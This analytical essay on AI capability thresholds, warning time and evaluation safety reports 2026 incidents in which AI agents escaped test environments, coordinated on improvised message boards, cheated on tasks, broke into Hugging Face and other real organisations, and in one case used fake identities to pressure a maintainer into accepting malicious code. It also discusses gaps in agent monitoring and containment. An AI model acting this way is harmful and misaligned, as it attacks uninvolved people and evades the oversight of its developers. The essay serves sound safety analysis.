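| December 2025 | 8 months | 24 months |
| Later estimate, 2.5 million tokens | 4.7 months | 14 months |
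| Recent models, 2.5 million tokens | 67 to 91 days | 7 to 9 months |
| Recent models, 50 million tokens | 40 to 50 days | 4 to 5 months |

If a hospital that needs 18 months to replace its vulnerable equipment started today, it would finish six months early on the first estimate and four months late on the second.

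## Whether early warning leads to defence in time

A hospital that learns today that agents will defeat its defences in 14 months won't start replacing equipment tomorrow. Somebody has to believe the forecast, find the money and sign the order. The timing condition assumed that defenders begin work as soon as they know of the danger. If they take a further time $a$ to begin, the condition becomes

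$$k + a + d \le T.$$

Suppose the replacement takes 18 months ($d$) and the board takes six months to approve it ($a$). The hospital then needs two years' notice. Better tests can make $k$ earlier but can't shorten $a$, so the hospital may not finish the replacement in time even if the warning is early and accurate.

### From a test result to a safeguard

AI companies try to shorten $a$ by deciding in advance how they will respond to a test result. A company that sets a capability threshold describes an ability that would be dangerous, chooses tests that should reveal it, and names the safeguards it will apply to a model that has it. It then runs the tests during development. If a model reaches the threshold, the company should only have to carry out its earlier decision. It made that decision before it had a finished model to sell, when it had less reason to set a low standard.

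OpenAI's version is the Preparedness Framework. In the April 2025 edition, a model is "High" in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical model also needs them during development. Axios reported in August 2026 that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules, so these details may change.

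*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains the threshold for automated AI research in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic can also reach it if its models start to improve twice as fast, making as much progress in one year as they previously would have made in two. More staff or chips could have the same effect, so automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring even greater acceleration if it continues.

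Anthropic distinguishes this from doubling its researchers' productivity. A researcher who writes code twice as fast may still wait just as long for a training run to finish.

The policy also describes what Anthropic plans to have in place at the threshold. The company wants to record all its critical AI development and use AI to search the records for security threats from people or AI systems. It also plans security research, systematic checks of its models' alignment, and better testing of its product safeguards.

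Some of that testing was ready early. In February 2026, Anthropic aimed to find jailbreaks of its chemical and biological weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company built an automated system to do this, compared the system with bounties run between April and September, and met the goal on 6 October, almost three months before the deadline. Anthropic was only moderately confident of success, so it was sensible to start well before it needed the result.

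Anthropic had also promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place, but it dropped the pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February that year. Semafor and Transformer, two news outlets, reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy now separates Anthropic's own plans from stricter measures that it recommends for the whole industry but says it "cannot commit to following" alone.

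Dropping the promise to stop weakens the threshold considerably. A company that has made that promise can take as long as its safeguards require, at least for its own next model, whereas Anthropic can now cross a threshold with its safeguards unfinished and carry on. However, Anthropic might not have kept the old pledge in a close race with a rival, which would have left anyone relying on it in a bad position.

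### Early access to Claude Mythos

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and, through Project Glasswing, gave selected organisations access so they could find flaws in their software before attackers had a similar tool. According to the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Mythos has since found thousands of serious, previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser.

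The people who learned of these flaws could often fix them. Leicht and Phillips-Robins (2026), in *The Next Mythos Moments*, write that companies that control important software, such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks, used the private version to find and patch vulnerabilities before anyone could exploit them. They suggest that these defenders may have needed only a few weeks' head start. In the timing condition, $a$ was close to zero because the tool that revealed the danger also helped to remove it.

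Finding thousands of flaws doesn't make anyone safer until someone writes patches and the people who run the software install them. Mozilla can send an update to its browser's users, but a hospital may have to check that a patch won't disable a scanner before installing it. Attackers can also use a patch to find the flaw it fixes, so until an organisation installs the patch, it may be in more danger than before the patch came out.

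Organisations outside the early-access group had to rely on other people's patches, which don't exist for software that a small firm wrote for itself. The White House reportedly stalled a rollout of Mythos to more firms, and officials gave limited computing power as one important reason. The government might therefore have been unable to supply Mythos to every defender even if it had wanted to.

The US government took longer than the software companies to decide what to do. Major companies with early access warned that Mythos could undermine the security of critical infrastructure. In early June the White House issued an executive order setting up a voluntary process for developers to share models with the government before release. Less than two weeks later, the administration banned access to Mythos worldwide and barred the public release of OpenAI's latest model. It lifted both restrictions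 at the end of the month.

Officials were warned in April but still improvised their response in June. Leicht and Phillips-Robins argue that a government with no prepared options may have to choose between a crackdown and doing nothing. A worldwide ban is also a poor use of a buffer if it takes the model away from people using it to fix software.

### How long the buffer lasted

The head start ends when attackers get an equally capable model. The AI Security Institute found that open-weight models lag by four to seven months on cyber tasks. If that lag held for Mythos, the abilities Anthropic demonstrated in April would have reached open models between August and November.

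Four months sounds like plenty of time for a patch that takes a few weeks, but a software maker may have a long queue of flaws to fix. Suppose it learns of $F$ flaws at once and fixes $r$ of them a week, and its customers take $i$ weeks to install each fix. If open models catch up after $L$ weeks, everybody is protected in time only if

$$\frac{F}{r} + i \le L.$$

In an invented example, the company must fix 120 flaws, fixes five a week, and has customers who take six weeks to install each patch. They install the last fix after 30 weeks, just under seven months. If open models catch up after four months, or about 17 weeks, customers have installed only 55 fixes and are still exposed to the other 65 flaws.

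The company can reduce the danger by fixing the worst flaws first and using agents to write patches faster. Neither step helps much if customers are slow to install the patches. If the customers in this example took 17 weeks to install a fix, the four-month buffer would be over before the first fix protected them. This is one reason Haigh's advice to fix vulnerabilities within hours is so demanding. The buffer is far too short for equipment that nobody can patch. The hospital that needs 18 months to replace its machines would finish 11 to 14 months after open models caught up, even if it had placed the order in April.

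It is now December, and the later of the two dates has passed. Whitehouse's November account of attackers using cheap open models shows that these models are useful to criminals, but not that any of them matches Mythos. Open models may take longer than usual to catch up with a model that was well ahead of its predecessors. An open model that matched Mythos's results on The Last Ones, the institute's cyber range, would be much better evidence of parity. But defenders can't safely wait for such a result, because attackers can download an open model on the same day as the testers.

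### OpenAI's move from High to Critical

OpenAI went from its lower cyber threshold, High, to its higher one, Critical, in about seven months. On 5 February 2026 it launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated, as a precaution, as High. On 7 August it said that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra, then unreleased, was Critical. Reuters reported that it also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stronger controls. On 1 September it named Astra its first Critical model.

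If open models trail by four to seven months, they would have reached the abilities of GPT-5.3-Codex between June and September. OpenAI therefore declared its first Critical model around the time anyone could be expected to have a High one. At the same lag, open models would match Astra between January and April 2027.

Treating a model as dangerous before there is proof shortens the delay between warning and action, but if the suspicion turns out to be wrong, honest users face needless restrictions. That risk seems acceptable for a model that might be able to break into well-defended systems unaided.

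OpenAI began rolling out Astra on 3 September even though the model had reached Critical. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers has access to the model's full abilities. OpenAI plans to widen that access through a programme called Daybreak. This gives some defenders a head start, as Glasswing does, but the first stage of Glasswing did not include a public release. OpenAI is relying on refusals to keep attackers from using Astra's most dangerous skills, which is a weakness given AISI's record of getting past such safeguards.

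OpenAI also slowed its own work several times. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results) for models it was preparing to deploy. It held back its largest planned run until 28 August. In late September it said it would pause all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models. Reuters reported that OpenAI then shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

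The August pause of internal work followed an assessment that Astra might be Critical, which is roughly how a threshold should work. The September pause, however, followed misbehaviour by agents. The Press Trust of India traced it to an agent that bypassed an internet filter during training on 20 September, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. On either account, OpenAI restricted its most capable models after agents had already acted outside their limits.

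In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had enough information to prepare for this, because it had treated its new models as High since February. METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, later spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitored its internal agents. They found vulnerabilities in the monitoring system as it stood on and before 21 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected production, but METR hasn't verified this. A better hacking test in the spring might have added urgency, but OpenAI could have looked for the monitoring flaws without knowing exactly how capable its next model would be.

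### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Outsiders could not tell from public models how close Anthropic was to its threshold for automated research. The Indian Express reported that the company finished training three unreleased models between July and October 2026. Its staff could use such models to help build the next ones before anyone outside the company knew what the unreleased models could do.

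Anthropic invited METR to investigate. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and studied benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI inside the company. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let METR use its models for free. Brinsa (2026) notes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR worked from records and interviews and did not ask to try the unreleased models itself.

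The public evidence for METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast comes mainly from AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's benchmark index. METR found that the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Brinsa points out that this interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how hard the benchmark tasks were, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the alternative assumptions fitted the data about equally well.

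The philosopher Toby Ord doubts that the trend itself became so much steeper. As 80,000 Hours describes his objection, Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. Suppose the index had been rising ten points a year and then rose 19 the next. If five of those 19 points came from the large run, the underlying rate was 14 points a year, or 1.4 times the old one. Ord's estimate is also about 1.4.

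After a one-off jump, later models should improve at the old rate. METR found that the newer unreleased models made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, also replied to Ord that the index was not METR's main reason for its conclusion, only the part that Anthropic had allowed it to publish. That may well be true, but readers cannot judge the other reasons.

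METR also got a figure of about 1.4 when it included models from all developers. Part of the doubling may be Anthropic catching up after a slow period. Another possibility is that its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, in which case comparisons with rivals understate its progress.

Anthropic's staff reported a much larger effect on their own work. In informal polls, they said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Even if the figure were right, it would be compatible with a doubling overall. If AI speeds up a share $f$ of the work by a factor of 12 and leaves the rest unchanged, the total speeds up by

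$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/12}.$$

This equals two when $f$ is about 55%. Once the sped-up part takes very little time, most of the remaining delay comes from work AI hasn't changed, such as waiting for experiments to run.

METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It thought other factors had probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's researchers had no consensus on AI's share. METR didn't think any bottleneck was likely to prevent further progress over the next 12 months, but it wasn't confident because its view had changed several times as it got more information.

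METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The full report ran to about 100 pages. METR could not publicly describe estimates of algorithmic progress, details of possible bottlenecks, or forecasts for future models, among other subjects. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. That check would have helped show whether the company was putting more into safety as its research sped up.

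### Whether Anthropic had crossed its threshold

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that its progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. It was less sure in the private version. Brinsa writes that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low but still found it "plausible" that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one set of figures in the private report and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

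METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by then. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Based on the later assessment, Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, thought it had.

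They could disagree partly because a doubling depends on the baseline. METR compared October 2026 with Anthropic's own past. Anthropic's policy also uses a second baseline, which is how fast the company would now be improving without significant help from AI. If progress is twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, other factors alone would have brought the rate to 1.2 times the old one. AI would then have raised it from 1.2 to 2, a factor of about 1.7. For AI to double the rate by this measure, with the same 80% share of the increase, the overall rate would have to be about 2.7 times the old one. METR's range of 1.3 to 3 includes that figure, so its report alone isn't enough to settle the question.

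Anthropic's public position changed quickly that autumn:

| Date | What Anthropic told the public |
|---|---|
| August | AI-era progress had sped up by less than a factor of two |
| 26 October | It might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
| 2 November | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had missed an acceleration in the past |
| 9 November | Claude Mythos 5.2 had not met the threshold, though this was uncertain |
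| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress |

As Zinner explains, the last two statements are compatible because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's research as a whole. The policy lets Anthropic act on what it expects as well as on what it observes. This is sensible because a company that waits for a benchmark trend to show faster progress will always learn of it late, after researchers have built the models.

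Nobody outside Anthropic can check the expectation. The company didn't say which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected or when. It disclosed the decision in an amendment to its stock market prospectus, and Zinner found no separate announcement in its newsroom or on its policy page. Reaching the threshold is supposed to change what the company does, even though the danger is the same whether the estimate is 1.97 or 2. On 10 November, Anthropic said only that it was "evaluating the implications" and would publish further reports.

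### Anthropic's response

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. He defended the redactions for commercial reasons and because the details could show other developers how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes his promise of a report within weeks on how the company measured up to its policy, along with new safety and security measures.

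On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had taken a more concrete step and delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that the company had decided to require "a higher standard of alignment and security than we had". It would use the time mainly to protect the model's weights from theft and to improve its alignment. He wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if safety progress by January isn't good enough.

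Anthropic paused part of its work nine months after removing the pledge that might have required the pause. The pause shows that its safeguards were behind its own schedule, because it had planned to have strong security in place by the time it reached the threshold, and in November it judged its security too weak for the next model.

Six weeks is a modest delay for a company that is moving twice as fast as before. Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, Anthropic would make as much progress in a year as it used to make in 92 weeks, compared with 104 weeks without the delay. The real reduction will be smaller, because other research continues. Amodei calls the delay very substantial because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks could matter a great deal in a race with OpenAI, but it gives a hospital or a government very little extra time.

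Besides the delay, Anthropic may be moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to alignment and safety. RogerDearnaley, who commented on StanislavKrym's post, reads the essay that way. The move could do more than the delay itself, since it would bring the safeguards sooner and also push back the next model.

Amodei also wants governments to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. Such a law would restore something like the old pause pledge and extend it to competitors. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz is less impressed by Anthropic's attempt to lead by example, because he thinks its best practices are still woefully inadequate and its race to build superintelligence encourages others to race. A law would answer only part of this objection, because its value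 would depend on how strict its safeguards were.

### Knowing late and acting late

Anthropic's acceleration is the clearest case of people lacking the knowledge they needed. The company admitted in its November filing that it had recognised an earlier acceleration only after it happened. It also warned that as it uses Claude to speed up its own work, it may lose track of processes, which people may then find hard to understand or control. More frequent measurements and better forecasts could have helped it prepare sooner.

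Anthropic holds the knowledge that governments and the public lack. Mowshowitz wants Congress to see METR's full report, by subpoena if necessary. That would require no new tests and need not reveal the details to competitors. But legislators would also need people who could judge the evidence and a way to act on it.

In biology, the warning came early but preparations have been slow. Toner called for work on mitigations in April 2025, after OpenAI warned about novices and biological threats. In July 2026, Leicht and Phillips-Robins were still urging the US government to set up DNA synthesis screening and disease surveillance and to stockpile protective equipment. They warned that waiting for a dangerous model would leave too little time, because these defences take far longer to build than a software patch.

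A more exact test of how much a model helps a novice would be useful for deciding how large the stockpile should be, but Congress would still have to provide money and hiring powers to buy the masks. Leicht and Phillips-Robins thought Congress was unlikely to pass a major AI bill in 2026.

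## Whether testing and publishing add to the danger

Producing a warning that nobody acts on wastes money, and it can also do harm. Published tests have helped other developers build more capable agents, and agents under test have attacked people who had nothing to do with the test.

### What ARC Evals held back

When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it published a system card, a document about the model's risks and how people had tested for them. It described how ARC Evals, the team that became METR, had tested GPT-4 as an agent. Toran Bruce Richards, who wrote the early scaffold Auto-GPT, told the team that this description had inspired him.

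ARC Evals thought somebody would probably have built something similar soon anyway, since the developers of LangChain, another set of tools for building agents, had started without seeing ARC Evals' work. But it accepted that safety testing could speed up the development of agents, and it significantly redacted its 2023 study of 12 tasks before publishing it. Christiano said the published version left out transcripts, the details of the agents and any lengthy discussion of their strengths and weaknesses.

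Redactions like these stop engineers from copying a design or seeing exactly where it fails. They wouldn't have stopped Auto-GPT, because a description was enough to inspire Richards. To prevent that kind of influence, ARC Evals would have had to keep the tests' existence secret, and governments and the public would then have learned nothing from them.

### Christiano's estimate of the cost

Opponents of sharing can point to two effects, and Christiano accepted that both are real. Investors who underrate agents may spend more after seeing an accurate result. Engineers can also learn what to fix from a careful account of where agents fail. Either effect could bring dangerous agents sooner and leave less time for defences.

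Christiano expected both effects to be small. Companies were already racing to build larger models, so extra enthusiasm would add little. Most progress came from scale rather than from detailed knowledge of what models get wrong. Good ideas also tended to appear in several places at once. For example, several people independently discovered step-by-step reasoning within two months of GPT-3's release, though the technique took much longer to spread.

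He even doubted that speeding up agents would do any net harm. In 2023 companies were spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they were neglecting scaffolds, he reasoned, they would eventually notice and make all the easy improvements at once. Making some of those improvements early would leave fewer for later, when models would be more dangerous and time to prepare would matter more.

Suppose a publication speeds up agents by one day now, slower progress later gives back a share $c$ of that day, and a day of preparation later is worth $v$ times as much as a day now. The net gain, measured in today's days, is

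$$cv - 1.$$

Christiano guessed that $c$ was about 0.5 and $v$ about 2, which makes the gain zero. He was sympathetic to values of $c$ anywhere from 0 to 0.9, and thought $v$ could be much higher than 2, so the answer could go either way:

| Share of the day given back ($c$) | If a later day is worth 2 | If a later day is worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Loss of 1 day | Loss of 1 day |
| 0.5 | No change | Gain of 1 day |
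| 0.9 | Gain of 0.8 days | Gain of 2.6 days |

The argument works only for neglected areas. As Christiano noted, speeding up all AI progress by a day brings powerful AI a day closer. Agents are now among the industry's main products, so by his reasoning $c$ is probably lower than it was in 2023, and publishing something that improves agents adds more to the danger.

His guess that the benefits of sharing are five to ten times the harm from acceleration rests partly on the same argument, because he expected early investment to slow later progress. A lower $c$ would therefore make the ratio less favourable, though his other reasons for expecting little acceleration don't depend on it. At his ratio, if better understanding cut the total risk by 20%, acceleration would add back two to four percentage points. Even if the harm were three times his estimate, acceleration would add back six to 12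 points, and sharing would still be worthwhile. But he had no measurements to support the ratio, and nobody has produced any since.

How much danger testing adds also depends on what gets published. Christiano wanted testers to share their tasks, results and observations, plus small design improvements that they couldn't easily separate from the results. In November 2026, METR published its main conclusions about Anthropic even though the company redacted details that "could accelerate other AI developers". Testers can therefore withhold much of what would help a competitor and still give a warning, though outsiders then have to take more of that warning on trust.

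### How his premises have fared

Christiano also thought that agents built from language models were an unusually safe form of AI. A scaffold like Auto-GPT relied on a model to choose steps a person would approve of, and nobody had to turn the goal into a score. This left little room for reward hacking, in which a system earns a good score in a way its designers did not intend. He wrote that agents might reach human-level usefulness before serious reward hacking appeared.

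Serious reward hacking appeared well before human-level usefulness. Developers trained agents with reinforcement learning, which rewards a measurable result. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies agents' attempts to cheat on their tasks as a primary driver of the July break-in. It also finds that complex cheating became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that the training reinforced it. In October, the company's agents still failed more than half of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours.

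Christiano had made an exception for systems that developers optimise end to end, which he expected to be less safe. His reasoning about agents made of separate, understandable steps may still be sound, but the industry relied heavily on training for results.

He was closer to the truth about seeing what agents are doing. After the break-in, OpenAI ran its current monitors over the agents' written reasoning and found that the monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The company hadn't used such monitors on those tests. His warning about developers who underestimate their own systems also proved accurate. OpenAI (2026), in its first statement on the break-in, described the environment its agents had escaped from as "highly isolated".

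His list did not include the risk that agents can read what testers publish. Some of the agents that reached the internet found the paper and code for ExploitGym, the public benchmark that OpenAI was using. The code helped most of them work out the answers. It also led them to believe that the scoring software would check whether they had found the answers by the intended route. OpenAI's version had no such check, but in many cases the agents kept attacking Hugging Face for days after they had the answers.

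This is a reason to keep a benchmark's scoring code private, though not its results. Hugging Face has tried a different approach, telling AI agents in its public security file that a related benchmark is freely available on GitHub, so there is "no need to hack us" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

### The Hugging Face break-in

In 2023 ARC Evals kept a person watching while its agents worked. That person approved every action an agent took on the web, although experimenters sometimes let several routine steps run together elsewhere. They had instructions to stop a run if the agent was about to deal with someone who hadn't consented, or do anything unethical or illegal. In a phishing test, the experimenter played the victim. (An earlier experiment, described in the GPT-4 system card, had been less strict, and a model had dealt with an unwitting worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit.)

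ARC Evals considered whether an agent might evade this supervision by disguising a harmful action. Its results strongly indicated that the agents of the time were too weak to do so, but it said this might change as models improved. It expected capability tests to show when testers needed to be more careful.

By July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym with reduced safeguards to measure the full hacking ability of several models. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the benchmark's 898 tasks. Stuck agents escaped the test environment and shared discoveries on an improvised message board, although OpenAI had meant them to work separately. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among those 198. An unreleased research model caused most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol played a smaller part.

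The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one and obtained a limited amount of private data. They also got into accounts on four other services and gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face, quoted by Fortune (2026), said the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. A few agents read the message board and refused to take part.

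Hugging Face detected and stopped the intruders, and on 16 July it announced the attack. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) describes how OpenAI learned that it was responsible. After an internal investigation, the company asked for some credentials to be cancelled and was told that they already had been. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack.

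OpenAI could have known much earlier. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company missed several signs and failed to act on them. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 4 July, agents overloaded a shared internal service until it failed. The security team fixed the flaws it found and rebuilt the service, but the people in charge of the response didn't know about the message board. Testing resumed, and by 8 July the agents had built another one.

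Besides pausing training, OpenAI locked away the research model's parameters. It now monitors the written reasoning in all training and tests where a model at least as capable as Sol uses tools. When a monitor raises the most severe type of alert, staff must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI also asked METR and Redwood Research to investigate. They found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July. The public has to rely mainly on OpenAI's own account of what went wrong in May and June.

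### One contractor, four developers

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found that six, or about one in 23,500, had led to break-ins at three real organisations. The contractor Irregular hosted the test environment. Anthropic had told the models they had no internet access, and neither company knew that they did.

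In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a company whose web address matched the name of the fictional target, and got access to several hundred rows of its data. It continued after recognising that the company was real. Claude Mythos 5 published malicious software that ran on 15 real systems. It had reasoned that this would be wrong on the real internet, but then concluded that it was in a simulation, partly because the computer's date was in 2026. An unreleased model broke into a third organisation's application but stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

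Anthropic stopped all its cyber tests on 23 July, the day the review began. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions and might never have learned of them without the review. Anthropic said it would monitor test records continuously and check its contractors more rigorously.

It also judged the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi reproduces the critic Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic told Congress much the same in a letter, which it later walked back. The explanation fits the unreleased model reasonably well but fits Opus 4.7 badly, because Opus 4.7 had stopped believing the target was fictional and attacked it anyway.

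Meta's case came to light on 5 August. Mann, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, reported that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems during a test with Irregular. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) attributes the model's internet access to a configuration error, as at Anthropic, whereas OpenAI's agents had broken out on their own. Ticong (2026), in *Meta AI Agent Exploited Third-Party Flaw During Cybersecurity Test*, says that Meta was investigating and planned to publish more once it had established the facts.

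Google's Gemini had broken into three companies in May, also during tests run by Irregular. Google said the model ended each intrusion once it determined that the systems were real. Google learned of the break-ins in July but confirmed them only in September, after *The Wall Street Journal* asked. According to Willison, who quotes the newspaper, Google saw no need to disclose them because the model had done no harm and had stopped. He also reports that an OpenAI model attacked a real website during one of Irregular's tests because the website shared a name with a fictional target.

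All of these incidents happened in tests run by one contractor, and configuration errors explain most of them, so they are weaker evidence about the models than the number of developers suggests. They do show that one contractor's mistake can affect several developers' tests. They also suggest that models from any of the four developers may attack a real organisation when they are instructed to hack in a test and have access to the internet.

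### Tests with the internet switched on

The UK's AI Security Institute deliberately gave its agents internet access so that the test would reflect what a capable human attacker could do. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in the ten runs where agents targeted real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press one of the project's maintainers to approve the code, but the maintainer recognised the danger and refused. The institute found no harm, though it acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

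The institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system on the morning of 28 July, and the testers ended every run within an hour. But the misbehaviour had begun on 25 July, and nobody had been watching the agents as they worked. In some runs, a faulty prompt had made the task seem impossible within the rules. In others, the agent broke the rules even though it had the instructions it needed.

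The institute admitted that it had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and hadn't reconsidered soon enough. It now requires staff to justify internet access for each test. It is also adding finer network controls and live monitoring that can block an action, and it will check that the intended solution works.

OpenAI disclosed its break-in four days before the institute's agents began to misbehave. Anthropic identified its own three incidents on 24 July but didn't publish them until 30 July, two days after the institute stopped its test. An Anthropic model took most of the harmful actions in that test. A quicker public warning might have led the institute to turn off internet access in time, and the warning could have left out any detail that might help another developer.

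### Were the tests the hazard?

The test conditions clearly contributed to the danger. Testers removed safeguards, asked agents to hack, and in some cases set them tasks with no known solution. OpenAI later found that its standard ChatGPT instructions and scaffold could make a model over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym runs. Anthropic said the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour it found. On this reading, the testers created a danger that ordinary users would rarely have faced.

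Cancelling the hacking tests would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, but the behaviour behind it had already appeared in training. OpenAI's agents left their first message for one another on 12 May, during training, and first reached the internet without permission two weeks later. Willison describes other OpenAI agents that spent weeks exchanging thousands of messages on public wikis while they trained on web research. CSIS points out that agents in training had turned to exploits though no one had instructed them to conduct cyber operations.

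An agent's behavior in a developer's training runs doesn't prove that customers would see the same behavior. But customers do give agents impossible tasks, and most also give them internet access. OpenAI expects open-weight models to reach comparable abilities soon, and some people will run them without safeguards. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted by Willison, compares the agents' message board to email and shared documents, through which one hijacked personal agent could pass harmful instructions to the next.

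Deployment also involves far more runs than testing. If agents attack outsiders in 1% of 1,000 test runs, that is ten attacks. At a rate 100 times lower, a million similar runs in deployment would still produce 100 attacks. Most customers ask for office work rather than hacking, so the real rate should be lower still, but nobody knows by how much.

The best explanation is that training produced the tendency to cheat and the tests allowed it to cause harm. Without testing, developers would still have had models that cheat, and fewer chances to find out. But OpenAI could have learned the same thing without harming Hugging Face if it had monitored the test and stopped it at the first attempt to reach the internet.

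### Containing the next test

A rough formula shows where a tester can reduce the danger. Suppose there are $n$ runs, the agent tries to leave the test in a share $a$ of them, containment fails in a share $f$ of those attempts, and monitoring misses a share $m$ of the escapes. Then

$$\text{expected breaches} = n \times a \times f \times m.$$

Suppose a test has 100,000 runs, with one escape attempt per 1,000 runs. If containment fails in 5% of attempts and monitoring misses one escape in ten, the expected number of breaches is 0.5. Without monitoring, it is five. If containment also fails every time, it is 100.

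The formula assumes that failures are unrelated, but in 2026 they weren't. A setup error like Irregular's leaves every run in the same environment open. At OpenAI, one agent's discovery could help hundreds of others escape. It is therefore as important to separate agents from one another as from the internet.

Most of the proposed standards aim to make containment fail less often. Siddik (2026), in *Cyber-Capable AI Agents*, treats the test environment as part of the security boundary and sets out a short protocol. Testers should:

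- state the goal and its limits;
- list every tool, credential and network route the agent could use;
- test those routes before the run;
- keep network records and transcripts;
- decide in advance who can pause the test, raise the alarm and notify anyone affected.

Checking the network routes would have been particularly useful at Irregular, where the error existed before any agent started. It is less reliable against agents that find unknown flaws, as OpenAI's did. OpenAI is therefore building controls meant to stop an agent that breaks through one barrier from reaching the internet or other internal networks. It also plans to have its own models attack these barriers continuously to find weak points first.

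Testers can also give agents less reason to leave. Anthropic thinks Claude might not have gone onto the internet if the prompt had said which systems were off limits. OpenAI is training models to report a broken task or stop safely instead of trying increasingly risky ways to finish it. Neither measure is enough alone, since Astra sometimes attacked targets that its instructions had ruled out. The institute thinks good containment shouldn't depend on the model choosing to respect its boundaries.

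Stricter containment makes some tests less realistic. An agent without internet access can't show everything a criminal's agent could do, and testing an agent with very clear instructions reveals little about how it behaves when instructions are vague. CSIS accepts this loss of realism. It argues that tests should not perfectly reproduce systems such as classified networks, and that testers should state what their results leave out. A fully simulated setting like the one Souly and colleagues used partly solves the problem. It protects outsiders, but the agent may recognize that the setting is simulated.

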